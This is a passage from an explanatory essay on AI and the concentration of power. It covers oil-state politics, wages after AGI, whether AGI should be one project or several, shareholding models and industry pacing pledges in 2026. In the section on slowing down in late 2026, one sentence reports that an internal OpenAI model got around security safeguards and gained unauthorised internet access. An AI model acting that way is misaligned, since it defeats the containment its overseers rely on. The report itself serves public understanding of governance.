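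One institution might protect people from another. For example, a democratic government could tax AI companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it for their income. The government would then have economic power over them instead of the reverse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is questionable because people would lose their influence over years and could use what they still had. Workers who saw their jobs disappearing could strike while strikes still worked, and voters could demand limits on automation. The counterargument is that companies growing rich from AI would spend some of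 the money on lobbying, and that a country that slowed down would fear falling behind its rivals. With gradual change, there would also never be a clear moment when people had to react.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) puts more weight on the choices of those in power. It argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because the investment pays. Technology companies could not do without programmers, for example, so they offered them free meals and laundry. With AGI, states and companies would earn more by spending the same money on chips, robots and power stations.

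Drago and Laine also think outsiders would find it harder to rise. Today, rich people struggle to turn money into results, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to take orders. That gives a gifted founder or campaigner with little money a chance against them. The talent of AI systems can be copied and bought, so those who started with the most capital would keep their advantage. This would weaken opposition even if nobody banned it, because opposition has usually relied mainly on capable people.

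Much would depend on how cheap the best AI became. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare, in which bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large infantry forces, and power spread more widely. AI might also spread power if anyone could run it cheaply, but would be more likely to concentrate it if it needed a billion-dollar data centre. The comparison is imperfect because iron weapons still needed people to wield them, and AI might not.

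### How much the US government depends on workers

The American tax system shows how large the change in incentives could be. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the federal government collected $5,235 billion. Individual income taxes brought in $2,656 billion and payroll taxes $1,748 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Those two taxes made up 84% of revenue, while corporate income taxes made up under 9%.

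Some of that 84% comes from investments and business income rather than wages. Withheld taxes, most of which employers take out of pay, are a better measure of revenue from wages. They made up $2,228 billion of the $3,320 billion collected in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, or 67% (CBO, *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026*, 2026). Revenue for the whole year was $5.40 trillion (Burns, *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*, 2026). If the share was the same all year, withheld taxes came to about $3.62 trillion.

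Suppose wages fell, wage taxes fell in proportion, and the government replaced all the lost money by taxing AI companies.

| Fall in total wages | Wage taxes lost | Share of federal revenue that would come from the new AI taxes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.36 trillion | 7% |
| 45% | $1.63 trillion | 30% |
| 90% | $3.26 trillion | 60% |
| 100% | $3.62 trillion | 67% |

Drago and Laine report that Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. A United States without any wages would be closer to Saudi Arabia than to Norway. The proportions are rough because high earners pay higher rates of income tax, and the lost revenue would therefore depend on which jobs disappeared first.

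The government could probably afford the change. Americans earn roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, and withheld taxes take about 28% of that. If the lost wages became company profits, a 28% tax on them would replace the revenue. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, though companies usually pay less after deductions. The government would have to raise the rate, close loopholes and stop companies from moving profits abroad, but it would not need taxes on workers' wages to fund itself.

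The state would, however, have less reason to invest in its people. Suppose a child's schooling costs the state $150,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $1 million. If the state taxes those earnings at 28%, it gets back $280,000. If AI reduced the gain in earnings to $100,000, the state would get back $28,000 and lose most of what it spent. Parents and voters might still want good schools.

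Taxpayers cannot easily withhold wage taxes to pressure a ruler, because employers hand the money over. The ruler is restrained instead by wanting a productive population, and this restraint works slowly. A few AI companies that paid most of the taxes could threaten to move or stop investing, which would put pressure on a government much faster than 160 million workers could.

### What oil-rich states can teach

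Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from payments for a natural resource instead of from taxes on its people. Drago and Laine take the name of their "intelligence curse" from the resource curse, the tendency of such countries to have worse government and slower growth. They expect AGI to resemble oil because it would cost a great deal to develop, a few organisations would control it, and its owners would need few other people.

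*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, found support for a political version of the resource curse. Among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. Ross proposed that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spending high, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and that it also pays for stronger security forces. Oil can also make a country rich without moving people into the education and specialised work that help them organise. His later review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), concluded that there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

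Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this kind of comparison. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a badly governed country may rely on oil because its other industries have failed. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data from 1800 to 2006 and studied how each country changed as its own resource income rose or fell. In simplified form, their models look like this:

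democracy(i, t) = a(i) + b × oil(i, t) + other factors

Here i is the country and t is the year. The term a(i), called a country fixed effect, accounts for everything about a country that stays the same over time, such as its geography, so b measures whether a country becomes less democratic as its oil income grows.

Suppose one country scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while another never finds oil and scores 9 throughout. Comparing the two suggests that oil lowers a country's democracy score by 7 points, but comparing the first country with its own past suggests that oil has no effect. Haber and Menaldo found no systematic tendency for oil or minerals to make countries more authoritarian.

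But the country that stayed at 2 might have become a democracy without oil. Haber and Menaldo tried to account for this by also comparing resource-rich countries with others in the same region. Andersen and Ross replied that the period matters. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the oil, and Andersen and Ross found that from about that time it did make authoritarian countries less likely to become democracies.

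Their explanation fits the theory, since oil money can free rulers from depending on their people only if the rulers receive it. But the evidence covers a few decades, and many of the countries with the most oil are neighbours in the Middle East with much else in common. It is fairly good evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power, but much weaker evidence that it destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already highly democratic did not.

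Norway is the best-known example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it discovered oil, it already had a stable democracy, honest officials and an active press. By April 2025 its public fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana as another success, so a country does not have to be rich or European to escape the curse.

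Norway's example is less reassuring about AGI than about oil, because the Norwegian state still needs its people's work. If 30% of its revenue comes from oil, most still comes from other sources, and Norwegians staff its hospitals, ministries and army. No democracy has ever governed a population whose work it did not need, so there is no example of one that kept serving its people in those conditions.

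Autocracies with similar resource income can also treat people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. Deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

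Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of states like Oman to credible threats of revolt. Oman's rulers faced an armed rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, which gave them a strong reason to win people over. If that explanation is right, a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less reason to share. Drago and Laine add that rulers who buy off their people can later return to repression. A company or state that owned AGI would also be more independent than an oil state in one respect, since oil eventually runs out and has to be replaced by other industries.

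### Why elites extended the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a related explanation for democracy: why the rich men who ran nineteenth-century European states let poorer people vote, even though poorer voters would probably tax them more. They argue that these elites feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise to share their wealth.

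A revolution is possible only at certain times, such as during a depression or after a lost war. Elites can promise generous payments then, but workers know the payments may stop once the danger has passed. Suppose elites would pay workers 10 units in each year when revolt is possible, which is one year in five. The promise is then worth an average of 2 units a year. If a revolution would give workers the equivalent of 5 units a year, they would revolt. The vote might be worth 8, because voters can raise taxes in quiet years too. Elites therefore extend the vote to avoid losing everything.

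If revolt were possible in four years out of five, the same promise would be worth 8 units and elites could keep the vote to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, where the socialist movement was strong and permanent, got a welfare state before full democracy. In Britain, unrest preceded the major reforms of 1832 and 1867, and the government expanded schooling and redistribution after more people could vote.

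In this model, elites would have no reason to extend the vote if revolution were hopeless, and AI-controlled police and armies could make it hopeless. The model also suggests why a guaranteed income would be insecure if its recipients had no political power, since elites could break the promise once the threat of revolution had passed. But people in democracies already have the vote, and taking it away is harder than never granting it. Officials, judges and many politicians would defend it even if nobody could threaten a revolution.

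Other economists doubt that fear was the main reason. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of Britain's elite wanted a larger electorate. When there were few voters, politicians could win elections by giving favours to small groups, but a larger electorate meant they had to offer things that benefited everyone, such as clean water. On this account, some powerful people might defend broad voting rights after automation because they would be worse off under a government run on favours.

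Retired people are good evidence that voters can keep political influence without being economically useful. Most have no job to strike from and pay little payroll tax, yet the US government spent $1,575 billion on Social Security in fiscal 2025, more than a fifth of all its spending. Politicians rarely dare to cut it. However, today's workers support the programme because they pay into it and expect to retire. Nobody knows whether a population that had never worked would get the same support, or how long elections would stay fair if rulers no longer needed voters for anything but their votes.

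### Work and cheap goods after AGI

The argument assumes that people's work loses most of its value, which many economists dispute. Even if AI were better than people at every task, it would still need chips and energy, and its owners would use those where they earned the most money. Suppose AI needs one hour on a chip to do a bookkeeper's daily work, and that hour could earn $50 in medical research. A firm would hire a human bookkeeper at any wage below $50 a day.

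This sets a ceiling on pay as well as a floor. If chips became so plentiful that an hour on one earned only $5, nobody would pay the bookkeeper more than $5. In the model in Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), people can keep working after AGI, but their pay settles at the value of the computing power that could replace them, and workers' share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

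A small share of a very large economy could still be a good income. Total wages are the labour share multiplied by output:

total wages = labour share × output

If output rose tenfold and the labour share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same. They would rise if output grew faster than the share fell. Wages might therefore let people live well but give them much less protection against a ruler, because the state would get nearly all its income from other sources and strikes would barely affect employers.

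Some jobs may also remain because customers want a person to do them. Many parents would prefer a human teacher, and voters may insist on human judges. Drago and Laine reply that wanting teachers creates no jobs unless someone pays for schools, and that neither the state nor parents without incomes would pay. This is too pessimistic if ordinary people own capital or receive part of AI's profits, because they could then pay one another. But these jobs would still depend on how widely money is already distributed.

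Forecasts vary widely. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written about the economics of AGI, estimates a one-in-three chance that wages fall below what people need to survive before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125, according to Drago and Laine. They also cite modelling by Korinek and Suh in which wages first rise as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. In that case, workers would be best paid shortly before they lost their bargaining power, so rising wages would be a poor sign that they were safe. In another version of the model, AI never learns some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

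Competition could also spread AI's benefits through low prices, without redistribution. If several developers sold similar systems, medical advice, legal help and software might cost little more than the electricity needed to produce them. Even people with small incomes could then buy much more than they can now.

Low profits would also make it harder for a government to fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits. In Goldstein and Salib's imagined 2045, thin margins leave the four largest AI companies with a combined profit of only $400 billion. A 21% tax on that would raise $84 billion, about 2% of what the US government now collects in withheld taxes. The government would have to tax something else, such as sales, land or computing power. If it mostly taxed what ordinary people bought, it would still need them to have money to spend.

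Even with cheap AI, land, energy and raw materials would remain scarce and expensive, and their owners could capture much of the gains that did not go to AI companies. Drago and Laine also imagine an economy in which companies and the very rich trade mostly with one another, so the government could tax sales without relying on ordinary consumers.

### Jobs, pay and access so far

American workers' share of income has fallen, but the decline started long before modern AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share for businesses outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, down from more than 60% in 2000 and the lowest since records began in 1947. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, the growth of very large firms and earlier automation. The stable 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from data on the whole economy that treat self-employment differently. Neither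 figure isolates the effect of AI.

The evidence about young workers is clearer. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, even after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI mainly does the work instead of helping a person do it.

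Drago and Laine had predicted this pattern a few months earlier. They expected companies to stop hiring juniors before firing anyone, because a hiring freeze is less painful and less public. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, supports that part of the prediction. Among 285,000 American firms, those that adopted generative AI began to employ fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer. But technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the later rise in interest rates could both have hurt young programmers even without AI. The rest of Drago and Laine's prediction, in which AI replaces middle managers and finally executives, has no comparable support yet.

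*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found almost no effect in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched the answers to official records. Workers who used AI chatbots earned and worked about the same as they would have otherwise, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Danish and American results may both be right, since an average across all workers can hide a loss among the youngest. Both describe the effects of AI from 2025 or earlier, which was far less capable than today's.

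More recent American tax receipts show no sign of a collapse in wages. In the first ten months of fiscal 2026, individual income taxes rose by 7% and payroll taxes by 3% from a year earlier, which American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report* (2026) attributes to rising wages and salaries. Corporate tax receipts fell by 24% because a new law gave businesses larger deductions. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a government whose revenue starts to look like an oil state's, and by that test the United States is moving in the opposite direction. The test can mislead, however, because income tax also covers investment gains, and some of the 7% rise may come from gains on AI shares.

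Access to AI tools is spreading unevenly. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones, and that the gap had widened since the first half. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 found that Claude use in Singapore was 4.6 times what the size of its working-age population would predict, while use in India was about a quarter of the predicted level. Anthropic counts only its own customers, so its figures partly reflect where it sells. Neither company's figures measure whether users earn more because of AI or own any part of it.

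## Whether one AGI project would be safer than several

If AI makes rulers and companies less dependent on ordinary people, the organisations that control AI may be the only ones able to restrain one another, so their number matters. Some people want the US government to combine the work of American AGI developers in one project, as it did with nuclear weapons research during the Second World War.

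Several projects can check one another. Researchers at one company have the skill to detect a secret loyalty in a rival's model, and a commercial reason to reveal it. But rivals also hurry, which can mean less work on safety, and each extra project gives thieves another place to steal dangerous models from. A single project could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor and would have only one set of models to guard. However, nobody else in the country would have AI good enough to check its work.

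### Racing at home and with China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this trade-off for the United States and its allies. A merger would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the single project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the companies down without a merger. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

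Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is not worthwhile if even the best company's safety work is inadequate.

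The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Going faster now could widen the American lead and leave more time to pause before building superintelligence. A merged project would also have far more compute. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together used three and a half times as much as OpenAI alone. But China might respond by merging its own projects. Suppose American developers are 18 months from AGI, Chinese developers are 27 months from it, and a merger makes a country's research 50% faster.

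| What happens | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 18 months | 27 months | 9 months |
| Only the US merges | 12 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| Both merge | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Both merge, but bureaucracy cancels the American gain | 18 months | 18 months | None |

If the United States and China each merge their own AGI projects and speed up equally, the American lead shrinks from nine months to six, because China would need less time to catch up to where the United States is now. China might also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And a president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, however large the lead.

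### Security

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and access to the government's best protection. If each of four companies had a 10% chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would lose a model would be 34%. A single project with the same defences would have a 10% chance.

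However, a single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. It might also employ so many people in so many buildings that it would be no easier to guard than several smaller projects. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The government could also require or provide strong security at every company.

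### Power and outside checks

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and outsiders would have less of the expertise needed to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, since no competitor would be selling similar ones. People would then miss out on tools that could greatly increase what they can do.

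A single project would probably also work more closely with the president. Any AGI project will deal with the government, but a president can't supervise five companies as closely as one. A single project with close ties to the president would make a coup easier, because the plotters could keep the strongest AI for themselves and fewer independent experts could check for secret loyalties in it.

Careful design could limit a single project's power. The project might do only the basic training and safety testing, then let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid it to lobby or to invest in the media. But competing companies must sell good products to survive, whereas a single project would share its models only while its rules required it. Forethought has seen no convincing account of what would stop such a project from ignoring the rules once it was powerful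 enough.

### What would change the conclusion

Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain about this, and thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

Its conclusion could be reversed if it turned out that only a single project can be secure enough, that China would not speed up in response to one, that a single project can have checks its leaders cannot remove, or that regulation fails to restrain racing companies. The last possibility looks more serious now than in 2024, because AI research has accelerated and American states, not Congress, have led on regulation so far.

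The answer also depends on how bad people consider each disaster. Suppose one project would cut the chance of AI escaping human control from 10% to 8% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, one project is slightly worse, since the total risk rises from 13% to 14%. If dictatorship is half as bad, one project is slightly better. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who put it at 50% might well prefer a single project.

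Forethought disputes the view that the question is pointless because a merger is inevitable. The government can control companies through contracts and regulation, as it does with arms manufacturers, and it could stop a leader from pulling too far ahead. For example, it could make the leader sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If chips for the largest training runs triple every year and methods improve sixfold, effective compute grows 18-fold, so this rule would limit the lead to about ten months, which could still be too long during an intelligence explosion.

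### Four ways to organise development

A government that wanted a single AGI project could run it alone or share it with other countries. A government that preferred companies could encourage the whole world to invest in them, or leave ownership to the market and regulate several companies at once.

| Design | Who decides | Who gains | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The president and the officials in charge | The host country, and whoever it chooses to share with | The president, or a legislature that knows enough to cut its funding |
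| International project | Member governments, under agreed voting rules | Member countries | Enough members voting together, or a host that seizes the site |
| Open global investment | Directors whom shareholders elect, within the host government's rules | Shareholders worldwide, and governments that tax the profits | The host government, and in some versions a group of foreign governments |
| Several regulated companies | Each company's directors and managers | Customers, shareholders and tax authorities | Each company can stop itself, and a regulator can stop them all |

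A legislature may not know enough to act. Only a few congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.

Two common models for an international AGI project are CERN, the European physics laboratory that governments fund and run together, and Intelsat, a consortium that built a global satellite network and gave countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an international AGI project could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, or be set up quickly enough. It would not automatically end national projects either, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from creating a rival network, Intersputnik.

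### Shares in AGI

Bostrom proposes that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy shares in the companies that build AGI. He does not say whether there should be one such company or several. In the single-company version, the American government would help one company get ahead by giving it tax breaks, restricting its rivals' access to chips and letting it buy those rivals. No country could hold more than perhaps 20% of the shares.

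Some shares would carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have 10 votes and class C shares have 1,000. The company might sell these only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, or give class C shares to founders. The votes per share are Bostrom's, but the numbers of shares below are invented.

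| Class | Number of shares | Votes per share | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 million | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 million | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

With these numbers, a country could own a fifth of the company through class A shares but have only 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely spread, but only the company's rules would ensure this.

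The host government could still block unsafe products, vet staff and halt development until the company met its standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make these promises believable, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. It could also give several countries cryptographic keys and design the data centres to stop unless enough of them kept sending approval. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four approvals, it would take six countries to shut them down. Rich and powerful people in many countries would also own shares and lobby against seizure.

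Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Share ownership worldwide scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score 0.96. But he treats influence as proportional to wealth, and unequal voting rights could make control far more concentrated than ownership.

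The model has other weaknesses, several of which Bostrom acknowledges. People in poor countries would have very little say unless governments or charities bought shares for them. Voting power could also be concentrated, as three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, already control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. China could own a fifth of the company and still build its own AGI, because the United States might refuse to sell it the technology. If AI advanced too fast for ordinary regulation, officials might have to work inside the company, which would make the company and the government less able to check each other.

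Protecting investors could also conflict with protecting everyone else. An order to stop training might destroy much of the company's value, so the shareholders who were supposed to resist seizure would have the same reason to resist that order. And a government can punish a company without seizing it, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

Bostrom thinks the AI industry already comes close to his model, and Anthropic's 2026 decision to sell shares to the public brought it closer. But people who buy these shares get limited control, because Anthropic's trust can choose a majority of the directors.

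### Whether good intentions are enough

A project might use superintelligence to cure diseases and end poverty without asking anyone's permission. Many people would be better off, but they would depend entirely on the project's continued goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people in this position are not free, just as a slave with a kind master is not free. On this view, taking unilateral control of the world is wrong even if the controller means well and governs well. Winning influence by persuading people or selling them things is different, because they can refuse.

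The good intentions of a single project's leaders may not last. Most people behave decently partly because they need others, who can criticise them or stop cooperating. Someone with absolute power would need nobody and might hear only from flatterers. A project with that much power would also attract people who wanted to take it over. An international project with real public consent would be more legitimate, but an intelligence explosion might not leave enough time to get that consent. Having three companies instead of one would not be much of a safeguard if their leaders agreed among themselves.

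There is also a case for having powerful people with different moral views, because they are more likely to notice one another's mistakes and can make deals. Suppose each of 1,000 powerful people values a dollar spent on a shared good, such as protecting nature, at a hundredth of a dollar spent on their own private project. None of them would fund the shared good alone. But if they all agreed to contribute a dollar, each would give up one dollar's worth of value and get ten dollars' worth in return. With fewer than 100 people, each would get back less than they gave up.

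But adding people also adds danger if one person alone could cause a catastrophe. In the table below, one person in 10,000 has a vital moral insight and will act on it, and one in a million would destroy everything. Both rates are guesses for illustration.

| People sharing power | At least one has the insight | Nobody is a destroyer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.9% | 9.5% |
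| 10,000 | 63% | 99% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 37% | 37% |

The model assumes that powerful people are a random sample of humanity. A few colleagues who seized power together would probably think alike, so they would add less diversity than the same number of people chosen at random. The model also assumes that nobody can stop a destroyer. If someone could, far more people could safely hold power.

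The main argument for some central authority is that if AI let any small group design a deadly virus, someone would have to be able to stop every such group, including those using models that anyone can download. An authority could do this by inspecting developers and blocking dangerous models, without building or owning AGI itself. But to catch every misuse, it might need to watch nearly everyone, and whoever took it over would inherit that power.

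In an August 2026 interview, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He also worried that people frightened of losing control of AI would want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Altman has a commercial interest in opposing strict regulation, and his own company keeps its most powerful models closed. But his point doesn't depend on his motives, since governments have often kept powers they gained in emergencies.

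By the end of November, Altman was also calling for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These limits could rise as safety measures improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But competing companies can't enforce such limits on one another, so Altman's proposal also needs an authority that all of them obey.

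### Attempts to slow down in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They argued that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in September, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

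On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves AI capabilities.

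These steps show that a company can put safety ahead of speed while it has close rivals. But they may not delay dangerous capabilities by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones them by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

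| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| Limit of 15% on the share of compute used for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

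The estimate for the compute limit comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that independent auditors check how companies use their chips. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support for it. Counting the days of delay also leaves out part of the benefit, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it barely slowed progress.

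The release pause could increase the concentration of power. While it lasts, Anthropic's staff may have better AI than anyone outside the company, which is the situation Cotra wants to prevent. The wait is only 14 days, so this advantage is brief. A single national project that withheld its models would create a much larger gap, because customers could not turn to a competitor.

Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He wants the US government to be able to block both the release of a model and its use inside a company, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power despite its "many huge problems", because he trusts companies even less to weigh public risks against their own gains. The power would let the government slow several companies at the same time without merging them. But the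 government that removed Anthropic's best models from the market in June also tried to punish the company for refusing the government's contract terms, so courts would need to be able to overrule its decisions quickly.

Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues for starting in the US on the grounds that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. The US would therefore lose less of its lead by pausing, but it would probably still lose some, because China also does its own research.

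Britain hopes to bring other countries into an agreement in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on the same day as Amodei's announcement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, requiring developers to disclose risks and incidents, letting independent experts check developers' work, and ensuring AI serves the public good. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future.

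The compact would keep many developers and give them common standards, so it would avoid the main danger of a single project. Independent checks would also make it harder for a company to hide a secret loyalty. But the proposal does not yet specify who could stop a developer that broke the rules, or what would happen to a country that allowed the violation. It also leaves open whether "human control" means control by the public or by whichever few people own the AI.

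## Competition law and duties to give others access

Rival AI developers can check one another only while they stay independent and can get the chips, data and customers they need. Competition law (antitrust in the US) partly protects this independence and access. A company may become a monopoly by making the best product, but it may not buy its way to dominance, shut rivals out unfairly or agree with them not to compete. In some industries, such as railways and electricity, the law also requires companies to serve every customer on equal terms, even if they have done nothing wrong.

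| Tool | What triggers it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | A purchase that may substantially lessen competition | Agencies can stop the purchase |
| Bans on exclusive deals and on favouring one's own products | A dominant firm that uses them to exclude rivals, or a law naming certain platforms | Rivals can reach customers through the same phones and apps |
| Structural separation | A court ruling against a monopolist, or a law for a whole industry | Different owners run, for example, the cloud business and the AI models |
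| Interoperability and data portability | A court order, or a law naming certain platforms | Rival products work with the dominant one, and users can take their data with them |
| Duty to serve all on equal terms | Usually a law for a whole industry | The company must accept every customer, sometimes at a regulated price |

### Mergers and partnerships

Under guidelines from 2023, American agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

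(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Anthropic and SpaceXAI, for instance, used 19.4% and 10.0% of the five leading developers' combined compute at the end of 2025. A merger between them would raise that index by 388 points, to about 2,600. The agencies would normally measure sales rather than compute and might count more competitors, but any merger between two leading developers would be hard to defend.

Agencies can also stop a supplier from buying a company its rivals depend on. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia dropped it two months later.

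Partnerships are harder to police, because a cloud company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue or profit, and some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, give a cloud company sensitive information about a competitor and leave less compute for other developers. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law, and it changed none of the contracts.

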